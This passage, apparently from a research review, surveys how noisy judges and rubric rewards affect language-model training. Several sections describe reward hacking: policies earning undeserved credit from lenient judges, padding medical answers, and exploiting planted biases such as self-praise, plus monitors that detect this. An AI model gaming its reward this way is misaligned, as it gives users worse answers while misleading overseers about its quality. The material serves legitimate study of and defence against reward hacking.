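The studies use different tasks and measures, so their losses are only roughly comparable.

| Kind of error | Study | Rate | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole groups flipped at random | Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye | 20% | 0.6 |
| Single verdicts flipped at random | Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye | 10% | 4.6 |
| Wrong keys taken from the model's own mistakes | Zhu and Kang | 10% | 1.5 |
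| Wrong keys taken from the model's own mistakes | Zhu and Kang | 100% | 9.8 |
| Human mistakes in database queries | Zhu and Kang | 62% | 5.7–12.1 |

The two sides barely disagree at low error rates, so the dispute is smaller than the papers' titles suggest. Training suffered less when 10% of the answer keys were wrong than when 10% of individual verdicts were flipped at random.

The remaining difference comes mainly from whether errors persist. The flips are redrawn each time a problem comes up, so at a rate of 20% every problem has a J of 0.6 and teaches the right lesson on average. A wrong key stays wrong each time its problem comes up. If 20% of keys are wrong, the average error rate is similar, but four-fifths of the problems have a J of 1. The rest have a J of zero or less and teach the wrong lesson every time, because the program rejects every correct answer and sometimes accepts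 a wrong one.

Another difference, which Gupta and Joshi emphasize, is that the wrong keys follow the model's own mistakes. The model already tends to give those answers, so it earns rewards easily. Zhu and Kang measured average rewards 149% higher than with correct keys, and less varied output. This can't be the only problem, though, since replacing the keys with random numbers did even more harm and left the model worse than before training.

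Rubric judges' errors are probably more like the wrong keys than the random flips. Judges mostly repeat their verdicts, so one that misreads a criterion will usually misread it again on similar solutions. Zhu and Kang did not test rewards for intermediate steps, so it is unknown how much these repeated errors harm training when judges score steps.

The accuracy required also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped.

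They also report a study of answer-checking judges in which those with at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse and those with at least 92% improved it. Gemma 4 26B matched the reference panel on only 79% of the harder medical criteria, which falls in the range that made a policy worse in that study, yet the 8B policy trained with it more than doubled its score. This may be partly because a medical answer has about a dozen criteria, so independent errors partly average out within a single score, which can't happen when a judge gives one verdict per answer.

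Average results can also miss errors concentrated in a few tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied naturally occurring errors in unit tests that accept some wrong programs. The errors didn't grow during training, and accuracy on held-out problems barely changed. But close to half of the mistaken rewards went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a few tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.

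### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a and b can undo their average effect by replacing each verdict v with

(v − a) / (1 − a − b),

which averages to the true value. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a correction of this kind and a second one that Gupta and Joshi say needs only the false-negative rate. Both improved on uncorrected training. With real checkers instead of artificial errors, the gain was a modest 1.2 to 2.8 points, according to Gupta and Joshi.

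The formula increases the noise because it also divides the random errors by J. At a J of 0.7 they grow by 43%, and at LFM2's J of 0.08 they grow about twelvefold. The formula also has no effect in GRPO if the program applies the same a and b to every verdict before normalisation, so the published methods apply their corrections after normalisation.

The formula may be more useful for rubrics. If a judge is accurate on some criteria and poor on others, correcting each verdict with the judge's error rates on that criterion would restore the intended balance of points before the program adds them up. No one seems to have tried this.

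Corrections of this kind still assume that the same error rates apply to every case. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates a single pair of rates from a small labelled sample and leaves varying rates to future work. Zhu and Kang tested one of Cai and colleagues' corrections using the true rate of wrong keys, but it did not consistently improve results because the errors depended on the question.

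*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that when a language model checked its own answers, nearly all its rejections were right, but many of its approvals were wrong. The paper recommends trusting the rejections and treating an approved answer as not yet refuted. Developers using a rubric could similarly measure a and b separately for merits and flaws, and rely more on whichever verdict is usually right. They would have to repeat the measurement on fresh solutions during training, since both rates can change as the policy does.

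## How do models in training exploit the judge?

A policy can exploit a judge in two ways. It can earn credit for a criterion that its solution doesn't meet, because the judge is too lenient. Or it can meet the criteria and still write a worse solution, because the criteria leave something out. Both are forms of reward hacking, in which the reward rises without the improvement that developers wanted it to measure. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training makes high-scoring text more likely whether the score comes from good work or from the judge's mistakes. A more accurate judge helps with the first problem, but only better criteria, or a better way of combining them, can solve the second.

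Mahmoud and colleagues studied the two separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers, but its verdicts were not used in training. The panel and the training judge graded the same answers to the same prompts against the same criteria, so if the training judge's score rises and the panel's does not, the training judge must be the reason.

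### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the policy's answers to 300 test prompts and found the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is

points for new credits that all three panel members reject / points for all new credits.

Suppose a policy newly earns credit for criteria worth 3, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects the credit for the last one. The rate is 2/8, or 25%. A credit that only two panel members reject does not count as rejected.

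| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

According to the panel, about two thirds of the policy's new credit in medicine was undeserved by the end of training with the weak judge. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise in undeserved credit.

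GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria, but its starting figure is as high as 39% partly because the panel accepted only about 30% of the criteria for the untrained model's answers. The paper lists the judge's errors as 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These add up to 100% with the agreement rate, so they are shares of all verdicts, not the conditional error rates *a* and *b* used earlier. Out of 100 verdicts, the judge therefore gave roughly 23 correct credits and 10 wrong ones, which means about 31% of its credits were wrong before training began. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives about 15%.

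The strong judge's exploitation rate in medicine is therefore close to its ordinary share of wrong credits, so there is little sign that the policy learned to exploit the judge. Some of those credits may have been right, since GPT-OSS-120B matched human experts' labels on medical answers about as well as the panel members did, with a macro F1 of 80.2 compared with their 79.7 to 80.9.

For the weak judge, the rise in the share of new credits that are errors is better evidence of exploitation than the share itself. Part of the rise could occur because the policy runs out of real improvements, leaving chance errors as a larger share. But the medical policy's HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, also fell with the weak judge, from 0.293 at step 200 to 0.277 at step 450, though it stayed above its starting score of 0.214. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed near there.

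As conditional rates, GPT-4o-mini's errors in medical grading are about *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.23, so J is about 0.6. These errors depended on what the policy wrote, whereas random errors at the same rates should only have slowed learning.

### Three ways to earn undeserved credit

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation for each of the 53,447 wrong credits in the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into types. In each of the constructed examples below, the judge answers True when it should answer False.

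| Error | Share | Criterion | What the solution does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Proves that the sequence is increasing and bounded above | Proves that it is increasing and never finds a bound |
| Content inferred but not stated | 34.6% | States that x ≠ 2 before cancelling x − 2 | Cancels the factor without comment |
| Loose topical match | 29.4% | Shows that powers of 2 leave remainder 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7 | Says that the remainders follow a repeating pattern |

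In the first example, showing that the sequence increases may take one line, while proving the bound may take real insight. If the easy half earns full credit, the policy gets no extra reward for attempting the hard half. The judge's prompt told it to answer true only if every part of a criterion was met, so that instruction isn't enough. Splitting the criterion in two would make the missing half harder to overlook.

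In the second example, the solution omits the condition x ≠ 2, which cancelling requires, and the judge fills it in from its own knowledge. This is a particular problem when scoring reasoning, because the criterion is meant to test whether the solution includes that step. In the third example, the solution is on the right subject but never states the claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training.

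In all these cases, the judge wrongly marked a criterion with positive points as True. On a penalty criterion, the same mistake would take points away from solutions that only resemble the flawed ones. The study used no penalties, so it provides no evidence on whether this happens.

### Better scores, worse answers

The strong judge did not prevent the second kind of reward hacking. When the three panel models were given the criteria, they preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without any criteria, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

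| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As the policy met more of the criteria that reward content, its answers contained more factual claims and more false ones. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to those criteria, so the policy apparently made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

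Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the criteria encouraged this. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the points rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while 8.6% depended on avoiding something, such as a false statement. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria for avoiding something, down from 51.6%. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it by changing the criteria.

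The comparison without criteria was not entirely neutral either. Its prompt favored the untrained model because it included a separate conciseness rating and an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. However, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same preference in medicine with other judges. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of its comparisons and GPT-5.6 Luna in 93.6%. In creative and other writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, so the reversal depends on the task.

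### Would penalties have helped?

Exploitation of the judge depends on how many points require avoiding errors and whether the judge can detect those errors. The lack of negative points can't by itself be the cause, because rewording a penalty for an error as a reward for avoiding it leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their comparison on HealthBench, whose rubrics include penalties and give 22.5% of their weight to things an answer should avoid. Judges with and without criteria chose the same winner on 58.5% of prompts, compared with 27.8% with the original rubrics. Higher agreement would be expected if penalties keep a score closer to overall quality. But the policy hadn't trained on HealthBench's rubrics, and its answers to those prompts had grown less, so the judges had less to disagree about.

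Direct evidence from training is mixed. In the RubricHub experiment described earlier, adding penalties lowered the final score. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained a model to follow instructions and added criteria aimed at known tricks. Without these criteria, the model tended to write overlong answers or add irrelevant material that misled the judge. The paper describes this effect but does not measure it.

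*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favor of penalties. The main reward came from a preference model, a network trained on people's choices between answers. Every five training steps, a large language model checked 32 recent answers for bad habits that the preference model seemed to reward, and it could add one penalty to a shared list. A smaller judge then checked every answer against the list, and each penalty an answer triggered subtracted 0.5 from its reward. Penalties that no sampled answer triggered were removed from the list.

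| Task | Preference model only: best, late | With penalties: best, late |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical counseling | 3.69, 3.39 | 3.92, 3.84 |
| Creative writing | 58.9, 56.0 | 62.1, 60.8 |

These scores come from separate benchmarks. Without penalties, one opening word spread to about 60% of counseling replies, and nearly all the stories converged on a single theme. Neither habit would stand out in a single answer, so a person writing penalties in advance probably wouldn't think to penalize it. Writing penalties during training partly solves this problem. The result is only indirect evidence about rubrics, because the penalties corrected a preference model rather than a list of merits.

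### Penalties that other points can offset

When a program adds up the points, a solution can offset even a serious penalty with points earned elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that this summing causes much of the damage. A correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care may earn no more points than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to produce. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", a policy trained on summed criteria replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

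The paper's remedy is to group related criteria. A group earns its points only if the answer has every merit in the group and none of the flaws. In the earlier digits problem, one group might contain the first two merits and the edge-case penalty (3 + 3 + 4 = 10 points), and another the two criteria about saving work (3 + 2 = 5). A solution with all three merits that never checks its edge cases scores (9 − 4 + 6) / 15 = 0.73 under RLCER's rule. With groups, it loses the first group's 10 points and scores 5/15 = 0.33.

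The researchers also rewrote each group as a single description ending in a failure clause, which names something that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. They trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with several versions of the reward. In the table, coverage is the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, and appropriateness is the score on physicians' general criteria that the researchers kept out of training.

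| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups, no failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Changing only how the criteria combine recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers recovered almost none. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs, but they did change the incentive. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to recommend an unnecessary, high-risk test. The summed reward barely changed (+0.3 points) because no criterion forbade the test, while the grouped reward with failure clauses fell by 5.8 points.

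Summing is therefore part of the problem, but probably not most of it, since the best version still scored 17 points below the untrained model. Grouping criteria also makes each of the judge's mistakes affect the score more. In the digits example, a careful solution would lose 10 points instead of 4 to a false positive on the edge-case penalty. Putting all the criteria into one group also gives many solutions identical scores. When the researchers tried this, about two thirds of GRPO's groups of solutions had no score differences to learn from.

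*AdvancedIF* gives some further support for stricter ways of combining criteria. Training with a reward that required every criterion to be met led to an average score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 when the reward was the share of criteria met.

### What a correct answer can protect

A program can check the final answer to a math problem, a safeguard that medical advice lacks. *LongTraceRL* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about long documents, gives rubric points only to correct answers. Its model averaged 59.0 over several benchmarks, compared with 57.1 when wrong answers could also earn rubric points. In the latter case, the model drifted toward listing plausible names from the documents.

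RLCER lets wrong solutions earn rubric points, though never enough to outscore a correct one. If all eight solutions to a hard problem are wrong, the judge's verdicts alone decide which score best, and a solution can outscore the others only by exploiting the judge. *LongTraceRL*'s rule would prevent this, but the policy would learn nothing from such a problem. That seems a reasonable trade if the judge is weak, but with a good judge the rule discards useful information about which wrong solutions came closest.

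### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which biases a judge has or when the policy will find them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a known bias to the scores. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored answers against the rubric, and a second copy added a bonus of 0.5 to answers that had an irrelevant feature. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four kinds of bonus on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct (a set of instruction-following tasks).

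Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The researchers dated its start to the step when the gap between biased and unbiased scores had become large and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Dataset | The bonus rewarded | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | a particular tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
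| VerInstruct | particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | a particular format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps. Within each dataset, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature tended to accompany good answers. This makes sense because training that reinforces good answers also reinforces whatever comes with them. There were only six runs, but if the pattern holds, the most dangerous biases in a mathematics judge would be for things that good solutions often do, such as stating that the result has been checked. A judge with that bias would credit the statement whether or not the solution contains the check.

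Once hacking began, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the format, which Qwen3-4B could produce only 66% of the time even when asked to, though it could easily produce the other features.

The bonus sometimes did a lot of harm. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Models trained with the other two biases still did slightly better than the untrained model. A fixed bonus is cruder than most real judging errors, so the exact timings probably don't carry over to ordinary training.

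The researchers also used the experiment to test ways of detecting reward hacking. They built an AI agent that compared answers from different stages of training without knowing which bias the researchers had planted. The agent's best version was off by 20 training steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined one training step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A habit that looks harmless in one answer is much easier to spot by comparison with answers from 200 steps earlier, when it was rare.

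### Stronger judges and repaired criteria

A stronger judge is the most obvious remedy, and it reduced both problems in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. When judges compared answers without criteria, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak medical judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. A stronger judge need not be very large. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical criteria, nearly as often as the 120-billion-parameter version (92.1%), though agreement alone doesn't guarantee good training.

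*Rubric Armor*, the source of the self-contained criteria described earlier, tries to close gaps in the rubric before training starts. It repeats an attack and a repair:

1. A language model writes a bad answer that should satisfy every criterion.
2. The judge grades it. If it gets full marks, a separate quality judge decides whether it has a serious defect.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
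4. The program keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. A revision might, for example, add the correct location to a rubric that only requires the name of France's capital. Under the original rubric, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks.

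With the repaired rubrics, the judge chose the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics. On the two mathematics sets, repairing the rubrics raised accuracy by 12.8 and 8.6 points. The average was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out an actual bad answer.

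Policies trained with the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, and they did best on every measure that corrects for length or formatting. This is only indirect evidence that they exploited the judge less, because the researchers did not track how often the judge wrongly gave credit during training. Some gains were also small. For Qwen3-4B, one length-corrected win rate was 42.4% with repaired rubrics and 41.7% with unrepaired ones. A language model generates the attacks before training, so they may miss habits that only emerge later.

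### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the criteria unchanged but ignore a random selection of them at each training step. All solutions to the same problem are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns points only at the steps that use that criterion.

On average, dropping a fraction *f* of the criteria shrinks every solution's lead over its group by the same factor, which normalisation removes. What changes is the noise. If a solution leads the group average by d_k points on criterion *k*, and the program drops each criterion independently, the variance of its total lead is

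f · (1 − f) · Σ d_k².

Suppose one solution leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. With *f* = 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from solutions that are better in several ways. The researchers present this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

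They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the same weak judge as in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the policies on other benchmarks. The table shows average scores from step 400 to step 600, late in training.

| Policy | Medicine: no dropout, 30%, 50% | Science: no dropout, 30%, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2, 29.2, 30.1 | 50.4, 56.8, 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2, 23.9, 26.2 | 41.6, 47.0, 43.7 |
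| 1.7B | 16.3, 18.0, 16.3 | 34.4, 36.8, 37.8 |

At least one dropout rate helped in every case, and dropout required no extra judging. It slowed the decline but did not stop it. The 8B science policy peaked at 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with 50% dropout, and both scores later fell far below their peaks. Each setting had one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. So did a competing method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the solutions, perhaps because it concentrates the reward on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

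Duplicate criteria weaken independent dropout. If a rubric contains six copies of a criterion, as could easily happen in RLCER's combined pool, dropping each copy independently with 50% probability removes all six only 0.5⁶ = 1.6% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group removes all six half the time. In the experiments, group dropout gave better results than independent dropout in both fields and at every model size.

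### Knowing when to stop

Since quality often peaks before the reward does, developers could stop training earlier. They can't use the training judge's score to decide when, because it keeps rising, and checking with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap.

The policy first writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric in view. A program then calculates how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric:

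gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it).

The gap is normally negative, because the answers are less likely when the policy can't see the rubric. As the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric, the gap moves toward zero. If the gap stops shrinking or widens again, the policy has stopped getting better at meeting the rubric's requirements, regardless of the training judge's score.

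In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak lowered panel reward by at most 0.13%, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the training judge's score peaked. The gap is thus a good guide to when to stop training, although the loss it prevented here was small.

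It also can't detect problems with the rubric itself. If the criteria reward long, padded answers, a policy that learns to pad will close the gap. With the strong judges, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without criteria preferred the untrained model. With RLCER, the gap would also have no fixed target, because the policy writes new criteria as it trains.

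## What happens to a model's reasoning when its steps are scored?

Scoring the steps of a solution seems to make models slightly better at reaching correct answers. It is much less clear whether their reasoning becomes sounder, because most studies measure only the answers. Scoring can also lead a model to leave flaws out of its written reasoning, because doing so avoids the penalty for showing them. In one of Google's training runs, a model left a growing share of its shortcuts unmentioned.

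### How RLCER trains a model

In RLCER, one model learns both to solve problems and to write the criteria for scoring solutions. Sheng and colleagues trained the model on about 17,000 mathematics problems with known answers. For each problem, training works as follows.

1. The policy writes eight solutions.
2. Under a different prompt, the same policy reads the problem and one of the solutions and writes a rubric. It does this once for each solution.
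3. The frozen judge decides every criterion for every solution.
4. A program checks the final answers. It keeps a criterion only if its verdicts vary across the eight solutions and have a correlation above 0.2 with correct answers.
5. Each solution earns +1 or −1 for its answer, plus between 0 and 1 for the criteria that the program kept.
6. Each rubric earns the share of its criteria that the program kept, plus 1 for correct formatting.
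7. Training updates the model on both tasks.

The loop discourages the policy from writing easy criteria for itself, because a criterion that all eight solutions meet earns nothing for the solutions and lowers the reward for its rubric. The rubric-writing prompt also requires the solution at hand to score below the midpoint of the possible range. Sheng and colleagues added this rule because the larger model that supplied their first examples could not otherwise produce criteria beyond what the reference answer contained. As a side effect, even an excellent solution must get a low score under its own rubric, so the policy has to find faults or make extra demands.

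If all eight solutions are right, or all are wrong, the correlation is undefined and no criterion can pass. The rubric then adds nothing on the same problems where an outcome reward can't separate the solutions, so one of the main benefits of scoring the steps is lost. This would also prevent the problem raised earlier, that the judge alone might rank eight wrong solutions. Both points follow from the paper's equations, but the code may handle this case differently.

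### A small gain in correct answers

Sheng and colleagues compared RLCER with training on the outcome reward alone, starting from the same models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | 4B: outcome only | 4B: RLCER | 8B: outcome only | 8B: RLCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.38 | 29.38 | 34.79 | 37.50 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.21 | 30.63 | 32.50 | 33.33 |
| AMC 2023 | 79.53 | 81.88 | 84.53 | 86.41 |
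| GPQA-Diamond | 44.16 | 44.91 | 46.56 | 48.77 |
| SuperGPQA, engineering | 39.75 | 40.19 | 42.94 | 45.00 |
| SuperGPQA, medicine | 28.50 | 31.63 | 38.31 | 36.50 |
| SuperGPQA, science | 42.88 | 41.81 | 48.81 | 50.25 |

The first three tests are mathematics competitions, and the others are general knowledge questions that require reasoning. On average, RLCER gained 0.9 points with the smaller model and 1.3 with the larger one.

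The differences on single tests are too small to mean much. AIME has 30 problems a year and each model answered every problem 16 times, so the rise from 34.79 to 37.50 is 13 more correct answers out of 480, and the rise from 32.50 to 33.33 is 4 more. RLCER did better in 11 of the 14 comparisons and worse in two, which suggests a real improvement. But the seven comparisons for each model size use the same pair of trained models, so they are not independent.

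Most of the learning came from the outcome reward. On AIME 2024, outcome-only training raised the larger model's score from 22.29 to 34.79. Sheng and colleagues call RLCER's extra gain a "free lunch", but acknowledge that writing rubrics makes training take longer. Their curves show the outcome-only run leveling off early, so training it for more steps would probably not have matched RLCER. Using the extra computation to generate more solutions per problem might have, but the paper doesn't test this.

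Rewarding the policy for writing good criteria also seems to help. Without that reward, the 8B model still did better than with outcome-only training, but worse than with full RLCER. The criteria's average correlation with correct answers rose during training only when the reward was used; otherwise it stayed flat. The policy's score on its own criteria rose without the reward but fell with it, and Sheng and colleagues take the fall as a sign that the criteria became harder to meet.

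The policy could also raise the correlation by writing criteria that check an intermediate result and describe no quality of the reasoning. In the earlier problem about the digits of 2013, it could write "counts 11 years for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3". Since 11 is the right count, this criterion would track correct answers well, and the judge could decide it by matching a number. The paper doesn't report how often the later criteria are like this.

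### The run without an outcome reward

Sheng and colleagues tested whether the criteria are informative on their own by removing the +1 and −1 for the final answer and training on the rubric score alone. Accuracy on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025 rose steadily. In a control run with random rewards between 0 and 1, accuracy did not improve and dropped suddenly around step 200.

The paper defines the rubric score to include only criteria whose verdicts correlate with correctness on these same eight solutions. This filter uses the correct answers, so information about which solutions are correct reaches the policy even without the outcome reward. That is a problem for the paper's conclusion that the criteria provide a meaningful signal without outcome rewards.

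This leak could be large. Imagine a judge that ignores the solutions and decides every criterion by coin toss. If four of the eight solutions are correct, the filter keeps any criterion that happens to be True more often for the correct ones, because the smallest such difference already gives a correlation above 0.2. The chance of that is

(1 − 70/256) / 2 = 0.36,

where 70/256 is the chance that the criterion is True equally often for both. Eight rubrics with at least five criteria each contain at least 40 criteria, so about 15 meaningless ones would pass.

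Those 15 criteria are True, on average, 38 percentage points more often for correct solutions than for wrong ones, only because the filter selected for that difference. If they all have the same positive points and the coin tosses are independent, a correct solution outscores a wrong one about 98% of the time, so the coin-toss judge's scores would match the outcome reward almost perfectly.

Real verdicts are not random, and RLCER's criteria may well do more than this. But testing that requires a control that passes random verdicts through the same filter. A run with purely random rewards is not enough, because those rewards contain no information about the answers. Until someone runs the filtered control, the rubric-only result is weak evidence that the criteria describe good reasoning.

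### What the filter can't tell apart

A criterion can correlate with correct answers without describing what causes them. RLCER limits the length of solutions, so a solution that goes off on tangents may reach the limit before it gives an answer. "Avoids tangents" would then correlate with correctness because of the limit, even if tangents did no harm to the mathematics. In that case, rewarding brevity could raise test scores without making the reasoning sounder.

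The filter is least useful on problems that a model can answer correctly by a bad method, which are the problems where step scoring is most needed. Suppose three of four correct solutions state the answer without deriving it and one derives it, while two of four wrong solutions attempt the derivation but make arithmetic errors. The criterion "Derives the answer from the given equation" is then True for one correct solution and two wrong ones. Its correlation with correctness is −0.26, so the program discards it. A criterion shared by the three correct solutions that skip the derivation, such as "states the result concisely", could pass.

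Sheng and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B solved more problems when they put generated criteria into the prompt as hints. This suggests that the criteria contain useful advice, but advice that helps a model solve a problem is not necessarily a good test of a finished solution. For example, "Consider the years that start with 3" would help with the digits problem, but a solution can consider those years and still reason badly about them.

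### Criteria from correct solutions and known errors

The 2025 training method *AutoRubric* takes its criteria from the steps that correct solutions share. The model being trained, which has 7 billion parameters and can read images, attempts each problem several times, and a program keeps the attempts with the right answer. A language model then compares these attempts and lists the steps that recur. The researchers reason that a step found in most correct solutions is probably essential, while one that appears only occasionally is probably spurious or unnecessary. During training, GPT-OSS-20B checks each new solution against the list. The reward is a weighted average of the outcome reward and the share of listed steps that the solution contains.

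The resulting rubrics average 3.47 criteria and exist for only 26,144 of the 38,870 training problems. The missing third presumably includes the hardest problems, for which the policy produced too few correct solutions to compare. The judge's task is easier than in RLCER because it checks for specific steps and doesn't need the image or have to decide what counts as clear or efficient.

Agreement among correct solutions is a reasonable sign that a step matters, but relying on it also keeps any flawed step they share. If every correct solution simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes, that invalid step becomes required. A sound but unusual solution would also lose points for leaving out the common steps. RLCER's filter compares correct solutions with wrong ones, so it has the opposite bias and drops necessary steps that appear in both.

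*AutoRubric* reports state-of-the-art results on six tests of reasoning about images. It also measures strict accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if the reasoning leads to it. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49.04% on ordinary accuracy and 45.24% on strict accuracy, so 3.80 points came from correct answers that its reasoning didn't support. The researchers say that such mismatches are particularly common in models with heavy outcome-only training, but their table doesn't clearly show this, since one such model, MM-Eureka, had a gap of only 2.74 points.

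Another approach starts from a catalogue of errors. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, took correct working for about 3,000 school mathematics problems and had a language model plant errors of seven kinds:

- arithmetic slips
- wrong operations
- dropped cases
- confused units
- unsupported jumps
- stopping at an intermediate value
- filler in place of mathematics

A language model then rated all the working, both flawed and correct, on five qualities. Only 13.7% of the working was the correct original, so a quality that is useful for detecting the errors should get a good rating in about 13.7% of cases.

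| Quality | Rated good or strong |
|---|---|
| Understands the problem | 74.7% |
| Suitable strategy | 58.9% |
| Steps fit together | 25.7% |
| Calculations are correct | 19.2% |
| Working supports the answer | 14.0% |

Flawed working usually looked fine on understanding and strategy but failed on calculation and support for the answer. This is a concern for RLCER because its categories mostly cover planning, self-checking, clarity and focus, and only the last category leaves room for anything specific to the question.

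The figure for answer support overstates the rating model's ability to detect errors, though. Han and colleagues told the error-writing model to make the flawed working imply a different final answer, and they gave the rating model the correct one, so it could have detected many of the errors by comparing answers. These data don't test the harder case, in which bad reasoning reaches the right answer.

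Mang and colleagues, whose functional-equation example appeared at the start, studied that case directly. They call unjustified leaps to the right answer "miracle steps" and report that training with a judge and problem-specific rubrics reduced them by 71%. That reduction is better evidence of improved reasoning than a higher test score, because it concerns the flaw itself. However, the judge again gave an overall mark rather than adding up true-or-false verdicts.

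### When the judge approves everything

Han and colleagues object that prompted judges often give nearly every solution the same high mark. Their own training method, TraceLift, divides the work between two models. The policy, which they call the planner, writes only the reasoning. A second model, the frozen executor, reads it and produces the final answer or program. The reward for a piece of reasoning is

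0.5 × E + 0.5 × s × u,

where E is 1 if the executor's result is correct and 0 if not, s is a quality score from 0 to 1, and u is the uplift. To measure uplift, a program runs the executor three times with the reasoning and three times without it, then subtracts the second success rate from the first. Reasoning that reads well but doesn't help the executor earns nothing for its quality.

The quality score normally comes from a model that Han and colleagues trained on their flawed and correct examples. They also tried replacing it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted with the same rubric to give a score from 0 to 10. This judge gave the top score to 573 of 600 logged pieces of reasoning for programming tasks, and its average score was 0.99 out of 1.

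A short proof shows why such a judge is useless for ranking. Let q be the executor's chance of success with a given piece of reasoning, and q₀ its chance without any. If the judge gives every piece the same score c, the average reward is

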